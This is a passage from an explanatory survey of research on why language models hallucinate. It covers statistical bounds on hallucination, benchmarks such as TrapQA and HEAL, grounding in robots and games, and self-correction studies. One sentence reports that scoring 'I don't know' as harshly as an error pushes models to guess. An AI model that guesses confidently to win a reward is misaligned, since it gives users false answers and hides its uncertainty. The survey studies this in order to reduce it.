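Ordinary language models lack this property, and Bouyamourn proves that even a perfectly accurate training corpus would not guarantee true output. Suppose a model trained on such a corpus produces a sentence that is not in it, "The museum opens at nine on Tuesdays". Every sentence in the corpus could be true both in a world where the museum opens at nine that day and in a world where it opens at ten. The model computes its output from only the corpus and the prompt, so it would produce the same sentence in both worlds, and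 in the second the sentence would be false.

The proof is valid, but it shows very little. As Bouyamourn acknowledges, it establishes that hallucination is always possible, not that it always happens, and it gives no rate. It also applies to a robot, because two worlds can agree on everything the robot's cameras have recorded and still differ about the museum's Tuesday hours. Any learner that goes beyond its evidence can be wrong. The proof also holds the corpus fixed while changing the facts, which hides how text usually carries information. If the museum opened at ten, someone would probably have written that down.

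### Evidential closure at the museum

The more useful half of Bouyamourn's paper proposes a procedure called Learn-Babble-Prune. The system first collects evidence and learns paraphrases of it. A language model then generates a candidate answer, and the system prints that answer if it belongs to the evidence set and otherwise prints "I don't know".

Suppose the evidence is a web page with the sentence "On Tuesdays the museum opens at ten." The system prints the candidate "The museum's Tuesday opening time is 10 a.m." because it paraphrases that sentence. The system rejects "The museum opens at nine on Tuesdays", which a model might produce because many museums open at nine.

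The rule is too strict if we apply it literally. Suppose the page instead has the sentence "The museum opens at ten from Tuesday to Sunday." The answer "It opens at ten on Tuesday" follows from that sentence but is not a paraphrase of it, because the answer could be true even if the museum opened at noon on Sunday, so the system would reject a good answer. A practical version would have to accept whatever the evidence entails, and Bouyamourn sometimes writes as if the rule allowed this. Even then, the system could state nothing beyond its evidence, and Bouyamourn expects that the difficulty of collecting enough verified evidence would limit it more than the size of the model.

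This procedure does not require sensory input. One of Bouyamourn's two applications uses images, but the other uses an online encyclopedia, whose authors, he explains in a footnote, have already observed and described the world. So in the strongest formal version of the argument that models need grounding, they need grounding in evidence rather than direct contact with the world.

### Facts that appear only once

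Bouyamourn's theorem gives no error rate, but Kalai and Vempala (2023) derive one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* without mentioning meaning or reference.

Kalai and Vempala start from calibration, a standard property of good forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it makes with probability z also appear in real text with probability z on average. Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of real text.

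They also separate arbitrary facts from systematic ones. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, which no rule would let a reader work out. The fact that 572 is smaller than 120,523 is systematic, because a learner can find the rule that settles it. The bound applies only to arbitrary facts.

Suppose a collection contains a million posts, each truthfully describing one person's lunch, and 200,000 of them describe a lunch that appears in no other post. How often would a new post describe a lunch that is missing from the collection?

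To estimate this, remove one post at random and check whether its lunch appears among the rest. It will be missing exactly when the post was one of the 200,000, which happens 20% of the time. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians have used since the 1950s. In general, if n is the number of posts, the estimated share of new posts with unseen facts is

M = (number of facts that appear exactly once) / n

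At least about 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore describe lunches that are absent from its training data. If the share were smaller, the model would have to repeat familiar lunches more often than real posts do, and its probabilities would be wrong. But the model cannot distinguish the unseen lunches that happened from those that didn't. Possible lunches vastly outnumber the ones people ate, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

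The full bound, which holds for at least 99% of training sets, subtracts some corrections:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

If there are a million possible false lunches for each true one and the model is perfectly calibrated, the hallucination rate is at least 0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19.3%, even though the training posts contained no errors. A bigger model would do no better. Kalai and Vempala also show that this lower bound cannot be raised much, since some nearly calibrated models hallucinate at a rate no higher than M.

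The simplest version of the bound assumes that all unseen lunches are equally likely. This fails for people who eat the same thing every day, because a model could learn their habits and make fewer mistakes. The bound also assumes that the model produces text without a prompt. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship on actual models and found that the weights on M and miscalibration varied considerably with the model and the data. The formula therefore gives a lower bound and should not be used to predict a chatbot's error rate. *Innovation* (2026) separates the conclusion that some hallucination is unavoidable for a calibrated model once the unseen share exceeds the error term from the conclusion that the rate is then roughly that share.

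### How a model can escape the bound

Kalai and Vempala do not think hallucination is inevitable, despite their paper's title. A model that only repeated lunches from its training posts would never invent one. It would be badly calibrated, because 20% of real posts describe new lunches and it would produce none, but chatbot users would not mind. Bouyamourn's system avoids hallucination in the same way.

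This supports part of Sutskever's position. Further training can move a model away from imitating the distribution of text and towards making only well-supported statements, and it doesn't require images or other sensory input. Kalai and Vempala point to OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The comparison is loose, since calibration on an exam differs from calibration over generated statements. Feedback can also make false statements more likely, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error encourages guessing.

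The bound also leaves many well-known hallucinations unexplained. Most published articles appear many times on the web, in reference lists and on their authors' pages, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles. They also see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic.

### Would cameras change the arithmetic?

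The bound holds for any learning algorithm, and the same counting applies to data other than text. Suppose a robot's cameras record a million lunches, 200,000 of them unlike any other. If the robot described lunches as often as they occur, the same floor of about 19% would apply to its descriptions.

Drawing on his experience with video, LeCun told Fridman that when a camera pans across a room, a model may predict that there will be a wall and a light, but it cannot predict what the painting on the wall looks like. His proposed world models would leave out such arbitrary details and predict only what matters for planning. That seems sensible, but the improvement comes from not predicting what cannot be known, and a text model can also learn to do that by abstaining.

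Cameras would also help by recording things that nobody writes down, and a robot that can move could check the sign on the museum door. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data are a random sample, so their theorem doesn't cover a learner that chooses what to observe. Cameras might also make it easier to learn systematic facts about objects and movement, where Xu and colleagues found that text-trained models differed most from people. But the robot still wouldn't learn arbitrary facts about events it hadn't observed, such as what Alexa Wilkins ate on the other side of town.

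### Errors by models that have the facts

Both accounts so far concern facts that a model lacks. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked whether models also make false statements when they have the facts they need. Their test, TrapQA, appeared in July 2026.

The larger part has 2,925 questions about scientists. Hu and colleagues used profiles linked to Wikipedia to find pairs of scientists with very similar careers. Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fitted both scientists and added one detail that ruled out one of them. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, with Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the candidates. The answer is Fermi, but a model may answer Einstein because he is strongly associated with relativity.

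Each question came in two versions. One gave only the two scientists' names, so the model had to recall the relevant facts, while the other included both profiles. The researchers also asked about the decisive detail for each scientist in a separate question, to check whether the model could recall it. No model could search the web.

| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Errors when both separate answers were right | Share of errors made despite both being right |
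|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.1% | 0% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
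| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

The last two columns matter most. With little thinking, Claude answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. Models got both separate questions wrong in at most 5.5% of their errors. Some errors on items where a model answered both separate questions correctly may still reflect missing knowledge, because a model can occasionally get one right by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain most of them. Gemini's low error rate deserves less weight because Gemini helped write the questions.

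More thinking sharply reduced errors by Claude and DeepSeek, although it gave them no new contact with the world. This partly supports the suggestion that reasoning models might correct their own hallucinations, but GPT-5.2 improved little and Gemini did slightly worse. Supplying the profiles helped far more consistently.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to statistical shortcuts, though the error rates do not depend on this explanation. In their account, a prompt activates a correct association and a misleading one, and the model follows the misleading one if it was common enough in pretraining. Their proof partly relies on the assumption that the prompt does not help the model choose between the two, which is close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. They also could not inspect the training data. They tested one simple version of the idea, that models choose the more famous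 scientist, but models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues now suggest that the shortcuts involve particular links, such as one between a scientist and an award.

These mistakes are also hard to spot without outside evidence. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors on a small Llama model's answers and scored each detector on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors that used the model's internal states or its uncertainty scored between 0.53 and 0.66. One that compared each answer with both scientists' profiles scored 0.99.

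The second part of TrapQA supports LeCun's position better. It has 500 questions about everyday choices in which the prompt contains the decisive fact but a familiar association suggests the wrong answer. A similar question asks whether a customer should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Claude chose wrongly on 16.2% of the TrapQA questions, GPT on 8.8%, Gemini on 3.6% and DeepSeek on 36.4%.

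A world model of the kind LeCun describes should handle the car wash question easily. Given a dirty car at home and the action of walking, it would predict that the person ends up at the car wash and the dirty car stays at home. Experience with cars might make that prediction easier. But Hu and colleagues did not compare models that differed only in such experience, and some of their questions, such as whether to send payroll an original receipt or a copy, have little to do with having a body.

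### Which errors could contact with the world prevent?

Missing grounding most plausibly explains mistakes about how objects behave and about present conditions that nobody has described in text. A model that has never learned what happens when someone tips a full tray may give bad advice about carrying one, and practice could correct that mistake. A robot outside a museum can discover that the museum has closed early.

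A lack of grounding in the world is a poor explanation for why a model contradicts a document in its prompt, or picks the wrong one of two scientists after correctly answering questions about each. Nor does it explain why a model makes up an answer about an arbitrary fact it has never encountered, since a grounded system would also have to guess or abstain.

The awards that ChatGPT invented for Craig Smith belong with these harder cases. A journalist's prizes are arbitrary facts, and many appear in few places. Smith's CV would have given the model the correct awards, but a camera would not have. Without the CV, the model could have answered "I don't know."

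## Language models in robots, game worlds and image systems

Since 2022, researchers have connected language models to robots, games and cameras, partly to supply the contact with the world that text lacks. Signals from outside the model can override its choice of action in SayCan, are added to its prompt as text in Inner Monologue, and are used to update its weights in GLAM. Each system made an agent better at carrying out instructions, but it is much less clear that any of them made a model more truthful, because the experiments mostly didn't measure truthfulness.

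### SayCan: scoring each step by what the robot can do

If someone tells a kitchen robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?", a language model might offer to vacuum up the spill even if the robot has no vacuum cleaner. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) said that language models give such answers because they never observe the consequences of what they write.

Their system, SayCan, gave a one-armed wheeled robot a list of short skills, each with a description such as "pick up the sponge". The language model was Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. SayCan calculated the probability PaLM assigned to each skill's description as the next step, rather than letting PaLM write a plan freely. This restriction alone rules out the vacuum cleaner, because no skill on the list uses one.

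A second score estimates whether the robot could perform the skill now. It comes from a separate network trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when a skill succeeds and 0 when it fails. The network predicts the reward from the camera image, so its prediction can serve as a probability of success. SayCan multiplies the two scores:

score ∝ p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ)

Here i is the instruction, ℓ is the skill's description, s is the current situation and c is successful completion. Suppose an apple is on the counter but no sponge is in view. Three skills might score as follows, using invented numbers.

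| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

Using the language model's score alone, the robot would try to "pick up the sponge" and close its gripper on nothing. The product of the two scores is highest for "find a sponge". Once the robot has found one, the program adds that step to the prompt and calculates both scores again. With the sponge now in view, picking it up has a good chance of success.

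Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen and asked three people to judge whether each plan would achieve its instruction. At least two of the three approved 84% of the plans, compared with 67% without the second score. By these figures, the second score halved the share of bad plans, from 33% to 16%. The paper's introduction less accurately describes the improvement as nearly doubling performance.

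The second score helped most on 11 instructions that tested whether the system accounted for the current state of the robot and its surroundings, for example when part of the task was already done. It raised the success rate on these instructions from 18% to 64%. It made no difference on 15 instructions that spelled out the task in simple, structured language. The robot sometimes failed to carry out a good plan, and it completed 74% of the instructions in the mock kitchen and 60% in a real one.

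### Inner Monologue: results returned as text

SayCan did not tell its language model whether a step had worked. If the robot dropped the sponge, the prompt would still list "pick up the sponge" among the steps taken. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added reports from the scene to the prompt, such as whether the last action had succeeded and which objects were present. In some trials, the model could also ask a person questions.

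In one trial, the robot had to put any two blocks into a purple bowl, but the researchers had made the purple block too heavy to lift. After the robot failed to lift it, someone typed that the block was too heavy. The model then proposed finding a lighter one and finished the task. The model used the feedback through in-context learning, so its weights did not change.

The kitchen experiment compared this system with SayCan over 120 trials. In some trials, people deliberately made the robot's actions fail. SayCan completed 30.8% of the tasks. Adding success reports raised this to 48.7%, and also adding lists of objects raised it to 60.4%. The improvement was clearest when people interfered. For instance, in tasks that combined moving around with handling objects, SayCan never recovered from interference, while the version with both additions succeeded 75% of the time.

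These figures partly reflect the quality of the reports. In the kitchen, a person rather than the robot's vision system supplied the lists of objects. A learned classifier judged whether each action had succeeded, and its mistakes could mislead the planner by putting false statements about the kitchen into the prompt. Huang and colleagues found that the planner sometimes ignored even correct reports and proposed steps involving objects that were not there.

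### GLAM: training a model inside a game

Neither system trained its language model on the results of the robot's actions. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on the results of actions in a game, using a method they called GLAM.

The game takes place in a room laid out as a grid, and the program describes the room in words. The player has six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle, which can unlock a door. A goal might be to go to an object, put one object next to another, or find the key of the right colour for a door. The room also contains eight objects irrelevant to the goal. The player receives a reward for reaching the goal.

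The player was Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters. At each step, its prompt listed the possible commands, the goal, the last three descriptions of the room and the last two commands. The program multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each command to find how likely the model was to write that command, then rescaled the results so that they added up to 1:

P(a | p) = P_LM(a | p) / Σ_b P_LM(b | p)

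Here p is the prompt, a is one command, and the sum runs over every available command b. If the model gave "go forward" a probability of 0.06 and the other five commands a total of 0.04, the player would go forward 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the weights according to the game's rewards.

Carta and colleagues call their aim functional grounding. A model has it when its processing of words matches how a particular environment works, closely enough to predict and control what happens there. The environment can be a simulation, and theirs consists entirely of text. This fits Ma and Narayanan's (2026) argument in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that an agent can be grounded through consistent feedback from a digital environment.

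On average over four training runs, the model reached its goal 80% of the time after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A version of the same network without most of its language pretraining was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. The two versions also chose commands in slightly different ways, but the gap is too large to dismiss. It suggests that the model learned so much from the game in so few steps because it had already learned a lot about objects and directions from text. This counts against the view that learning from text contributes nothing to dealing with the world.

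Carta and colleagues then changed the game to see what the model had learned. Replacing the objects with ones whose names had not appeared in training made no difference, and invented names such as "faze dax" reduced the success rate by only 13%. The model could evidently reach an object from the description of its position without knowing what the object was.

Other changes had much larger effects. When the researchers replaced commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", success fell by 87%, to 12%. The untrained model succeeded only 1% of the time with the synonyms, so some of the learning carried over. The trained model also succeeded just 12% of the time when asked to pick up one object and then another, although it had practised similar sequences. In French, it reached an object 2% of the time, compared with 30% for choosing commands at random. Much of what the model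 learned seems to have been tied to the exact wording of the commands, because "move ahead" should have caused less trouble if training had connected the idea of moving forward to its effect in the game.

The researchers also compared practice with imitation. On the simplest task, going to an object, a model that had practised succeeded 82% of the time. A copy trained on recorded moves from a program that always reached the goal succeeded 73% of the time. With invented names, the figures were 74% and 63%. The uncertainty for the imitating model was around seven or eight percentage points, so this is only modest evidence that a model learns more from the results of its own actions than from imitating another program.

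### What a success rate measures

All three experiments counted successful plans or completed tasks, which overlaps only slightly with counting false statements. If a robot can't use a vacuum cleaner, its offer to vacuum up a spill implies a false claim, and a system that stops making such offers also stops making that claim. But a system can produce plans that work more often without making more accurate statements in general.

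PaLM's weights did not change during SayCan's kitchen trials. If someone had then asked PaLM in an ordinary chat when the local museum opened, its answer would have been exactly as reliable as before. Any improvement in the kitchen came from the second score, which does not affect the answers to such questions. Ahn and colleagues left open whether a robot's experience could be used to make the language model itself more factual.

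Inner Monologue came closer to testing whether a model's statements were true. After some tasks, the researchers asked the planner questions about the scene, and it often answered correctly. The planner relied on reports in its prompt, so its answers were grounded in evidence only while those reports stayed there. The researchers gave no error rate.

GLAM did change the model's weights, so it could have made the model's factual answers better or worse. Carta and colleagues did not test this and left the effect on the model's other abilities for future work. None of the three studies compared answers to factual questions before and after contact with the environment, so none provides direct evidence that such contact reduces hallucination.

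A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024), comes closer to such a comparison, though it concerns knowledge of the environment rather than general facts. It found that models trained this way adapted too closely to the wording of their training prompts and did not get better at acquiring new knowledge about the environment. A modified training method reduced both problems. This suggests that a model can learn to act well in an environment without learning more about it, and that the result depends on how the model is trained.

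A robot can succeed at a task without using its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) reports an experiment with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and directly produces a robot's movements. Across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the ordinary model succeeded 47.8% of the time, and a version that never received an instruction succeeded 44.6% of the time. The test scenes closely resembled those in training, so the model could usually infer the task from the images alone. The ordinary model's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it connected words to things.

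### Requests that do not fit the scene

Researchers can test that connection more directly by asking an agent to do something impossible. An agent that plans to put knives in a dishwasher when there is no dishwasher has, in effect, made a false statement about the room. People often make such requests by mistake. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that people misremember where an object is about once in seven attempts. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), 50 people watched videos filmed from an agent's viewpoint and wrote questions for it. Of the 500 questions the researchers reviewed, about 32.4% could not be answered from what the agent had seen.

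*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models as planners for simulated households. Each model received a task and a list of the objects in the scene, and had to write the robot's goals, such as a book being inside a box. The researchers then created mismatches between the task and the scene by adding an absent object to the request, removing an object that the task needed, or swapping in an unrelated scene with none of the required objects.

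Their main measure, CHAIR, comes from research on image captions. It is the percentage of the objects named in a plan that are absent. A plan that names knives, a counter, a cupboard and an absent dishwasher scores 25%. The table gives results for some of the models in VirtualHome, the harder of the two simulators.

| Model | Original task | Extra object in request | Needed object removed | Unrelated scene |
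|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 1.3% | 2.1% | 14.4% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 38.5% |

Models rarely named absent objects when the task suited the scene, and the stronger ones usually ignored an irrelevant extra object. Models did much worse when the right response was to make no plan. Thinking increased Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors on these tasks, although it had sharply reduced Claude's and DeepSeek's errors on the questions about scientists. Chakraborty and colleagues observe that models tend to fill in a task's usual steps and objects. More thinking may give a model more opportunity to do this, but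 they did not test that explanation.

Associations between words also seem to lead models to contradict facts they have been given, as with the scientists. When the researchers removed both the soap and the washing machine from a laundry task, models tended to invent the washing machine but not the soap, even though the prompt included the robot's list of objects.

Feedback corrected some of these errors more easily than others. The researchers told three smaller models which objects in their plans did not exist and asked them to try again. When the request included one extra object that was absent, the share of planted absent objects still appearing in Llama 3 8B's plans fell from 60.5% to zero. When the scene was unrelated to the request and every required object was missing, the share fell from 66.5% to 25.4%, and the other two models did worse. A model can still produce a workable plan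 after deleting an extra object, but it has to give up the task when every required object is missing.

Two of the study's other results show why its hallucination measure needs careful interpretation. A fourth kind of mismatch replaced object names with synonyms, and the test counted a model as hallucinating if it wrote "bucket" when the list had "pail". Using a synonym can confuse a robot's software, but it is not a false statement about the room. In another case, a model asked to pick up a cat correctly noted that there was no cat, then set the robot the goal of picking up some clothes. This plan was useless, even though the model had named no absent object and said nothing false about the scene.

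General-purpose models that accept images can now turn an instruction and a robot's camera view into a sequence of actions for the robot. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested several of these models on 6,069 instructions they should have declined. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined only 39.0%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model built for planning robot actions, declined 16.5%, so specialising in robots did not make it more cautious.

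Warnings and examples in the prompt sharply raised the rates, to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER and 88.6% for GPT 5.4 Mini. The robot model could therefore detect most of the problems but usually did not act on them unless prompted. A high rate is not enough by itself, because a model that refused every instruction would score 100%.

Su and colleagues address this by mixing possible and impossible requests. Their agents search simulated buildings for an object and must either identify it or report that it is not in the room. An agent needs evidence to report that an object is absent, because a plate, for example, may be behind something or on the far side of the kitchen. Simply adding a "not found" option and training agents on example searches led some to choose that option too early. Such a report may be true, but it is unsupported, so it counts as a hallucination under the broad definition.

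The score therefore rewards searching as well as correct decisions. An agent scores zero unless it reaches the correct room and makes the correct decision. Its score is then multiplied by the share of the room's objects it has seen, and by a factor that falls if its search is much shorter or longer than a reference route. An agent that correctly reports a missing plate after seeing half the objects and covering half the reference distance would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25 out of 100. The best system averaged 6.1, an existing navigation agent 4.2, and two agents based on language models 1.0 and 1.5. These very low scores reflect poor navigation and inefficient searches as well as wrong decisions, so they do not measure how often the agents made false reports.

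Vision-language-action models have the closest contact with the physical world of these systems, since they learn from camera images paired with movements. They do not write sentences, so their mistakes are not strictly hallucinations, but they show how loosely a trained robot's actions can depend on its instructions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a simulated robot that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When the researchers removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements as before.

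In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight such models on a wider range of impossible requests. In one group, they replaced an object in the instruction with something that was absent from the scene or that the robot could not match to anything there. The models still completed the original task, using the usual object, 64.3% of the time on average, compared with about 90% when the instruction was valid.

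When a robot failed to complete the task, it had often still tried to. Hou and colleagues compared each failed attempt with a successful run by the same model under a valid instruction. The arm's first 20 movements were usually similar, and it often approached the same object before something went wrong. Telling the models to check whether the request made sense did not reliably help. After this warning, one model, π0-FAST, completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often when the request was impossible, but also 38.8 points less often when the request was valid.

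*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) investigates what guides these movements. The researchers first put another object where the requested one had stood during training. Five models closed the gripper there almost every time, but they could have been following either the familiar scene or the instruction. To tell these apart, the researchers kept a scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three models still went to where the scene's original task had been. In others, the instruction changed the arm's direction, but towards where the requested object had stood during training, not where it stood now. Both failures give practical support to the claim that bodies and images are not sufficient for grounding, but not to the separate claim that they are unnecessary.

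### Objects that are not in the picture

Models that describe photographs make a related mistake. Given a picture of a table with a plate and a knife, a model may mention a fork that isn't there. Researchers call this object hallucination. Checking for it is a simple way to test whether perception prevents false statements, because the evidence is in the model's input.

These systems usually combine an image encoder, which converts the picture into vectors, with a language model, which predicts the next token from those vectors and the text so far. Errors can arise in either part. The encoder may miss a small or partly hidden object, or the language model may rely too much on which words usually come next. Forks often accompany knives in text, so after "a plate, a knife and a" the word "fork" is likely even if the picture shows no fork.

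Comparing a word's probability with and without the image can reveal this influence. If "fork" has a probability of 0.6 in both cases, the image did not affect the choice. Some systems make this comparison as they generate text and favour words that the image makes more likely.

A picture of a scene can be slightly less effective than a written description at preventing hallucination, though providing both can work better than either alone. In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues gave three models a household scene as a picture, a text list or both, with a request that mentioned an object not in the scene. The models included the absent object in 32% to 47% of cases with the picture alone, 30% to 41% with the list alone, and 24% to 36% with both.

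Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, tried to reduce such errors by further training LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that answers questions about images. Their method takes pairs of answers to the same question and trains the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. They wanted to know where the preferred answers should come from. Many developers take them from people or a stronger model (off-policy data), but they can also come from the model being trained (on-policy data).

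Their argument for on-policy data starts from a known result about this kind of training. The ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

weight × original probability

where the weight is larger for better answers. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the model answers "three" with probability 0.5, "two" with probability 0.2 and something else with probability 0.3. If training gives the correct answer a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 1, the rescaled probability of "two" rises to 0.5, and that of "three" falls to about 0.31. But a careful sentence written by someone else might have had an original probability of one in a trillion. Multiplying that by 4 has no practical effect. Training therefore works better on correct answers that the model already gives some of the time.

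Yu and colleagues go further and argue that off-policy training cannot overturn a model's most common hallucinations. Their proof compares the most likely wrong token with correct tokens that do not appear in the training answer. It leaves out the correct token in that answer, which training directly makes more likely, so the conclusion is too strong. Their own results also contradict this conclusion, since off-policy training reduced hallucination on one of their tests.

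In the experiment, the researchers first trained the model with reference answers as the preferred ones. The model then produced five answers to each question, and a separate classifier with access to the correct answer estimated how likely each was to contain a hallucination. The researchers used the answer least likely to contain one as the preferred answer and the most likely as the rejected answer. They discarded a question if all five answers were good or all five were bad, because the preferred answer from an all-bad set would contain a hallucination.

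For the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 61% to 30% on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, with answers marked by GPT-4. When the model described 300 images in detail, the share of objects it named that were not in the picture fell from 16.0% to 3.0%.

A direct comparison on the same descriptions supports on-policy data. After the first round of training, a sentence-level measure of hallucination was 48.7%. A second round reduced it to 24.3% when the preferred answers were reference answers, and to 13.7% when they were the model's own. On MMHal-Bench, the second round lowered the rate from 50% to 48% with reference answers and to 34% with the model's own. These figures exclude a further adjustment that gave more weight to some training pairs and slightly improved the final results.

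After training, the model also named somewhat fewer of the objects in the pictures (48.6% on another test, down from 51.6%). The share of its answers with hallucinations fell much further, from 34.7% to 13.6%, so it had not simply become less informative.

The model already received images, and the new training taught it to describe them more accurately. This improvement depended on judging its answers reliably. When the researchers kept questions whose five answers were all good or all bad, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 65%, slightly higher than before any of this training.

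## Checking an answer against search results, program runs and simulators

Yu and colleagues reduced false descriptions of photographs by changing a model's weights. Checking each answer while the model is working takes fewer resources and leaves the weights unchanged. Software around the model can search the web, run code the model has written or try out a plan in a simulator, then add the result to the prompt so that the model can revise. The model can also revise without new information, and comparing the two procedures shows how much of an improvement comes from the outside result and how much from a second try.

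### Asking a model to reconsider

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer without outside information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this by having models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again with the review in the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

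Earlier studies had reported large gains from similar procedures. Huang and colleagues found that some of those experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only when its answer was wrong. That rule cannot lower accuracy, because the model never changes a right answer. With the key, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense test rose to 89.7%.

Another reported gain, in a writing task, came about because the earlier study's review prompt gave clearer instructions than its first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before reviewing its work and 75.1 afterward. They concluded that models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct, and that asking a model to review an answer could lead it away from a good one.

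### Adding an outside result

In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model checked its answers to factual questions against search results. It wrote a query, and a program returned up to 400 characters from the top page on Google. The model then critiqued its answer and revised it, for up to three rounds. If it had first answered that a museum opened at nine, a passage from the museum's page listing a different time would give it a reason to change the answer that rereading its own sentence could not.

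They also ran a version without the search engine, in which the model used the same prompts but wrote the "evidence" itself. The table gives the share of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched an accepted answer, on 500 questions from each of three tests.

| Test | First answer | Revised without search | Revised with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
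| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the search results, and running code made less difference. When ChatGPT solved GSM8K problems by writing short programs, revision raised its score from 72.5% to 78.2% with the results of running them and to 77.0% without. The small difference is understandable, since a program that adds two numbers when it should subtract them will still run without an error message. Its output reveals the mistake only if someone knows roughly what the answer should be.

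Around the same time, Peng, Galley and colleagues (2023), in *Check your facts and try again*, gave a model retrieved information and used an automatic score for factual accuracy to decide when it should revise its answer. They reported that ChatGPT hallucinated significantly less without losing fluency or useful content.

### When a second look helps

Later experiments gave mixed results on whether models need outside tools to correct their answers. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a method called Reflexion with and without such tools. On HotpotQA, the average score across several models was 80.8% before correction, 69.5% after Reflexion without tools and 88.0% after Reflexion with them. But Reflexion's designers built it to use tools, so removing them may have left it unusually weak. Another method, Self-Refine, raised the average from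 80.8% to 85.5% without tools.

Self-Refine also raised the average score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%, beating every method with tools. But the starting score is suspiciously low, because GPQA questions usually have four options and random guessing would score about 25%. Some of the gain may therefore have come from fixing a poor first prompt, as in the writing task.

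Whether self-correction helps also depends on the kind of question. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles in which a solution must satisfy a list of conditions. These puzzles are hard to solve, but checking a solution only requires going through the list. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% after reviewing its answers, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. But on expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of about one point.

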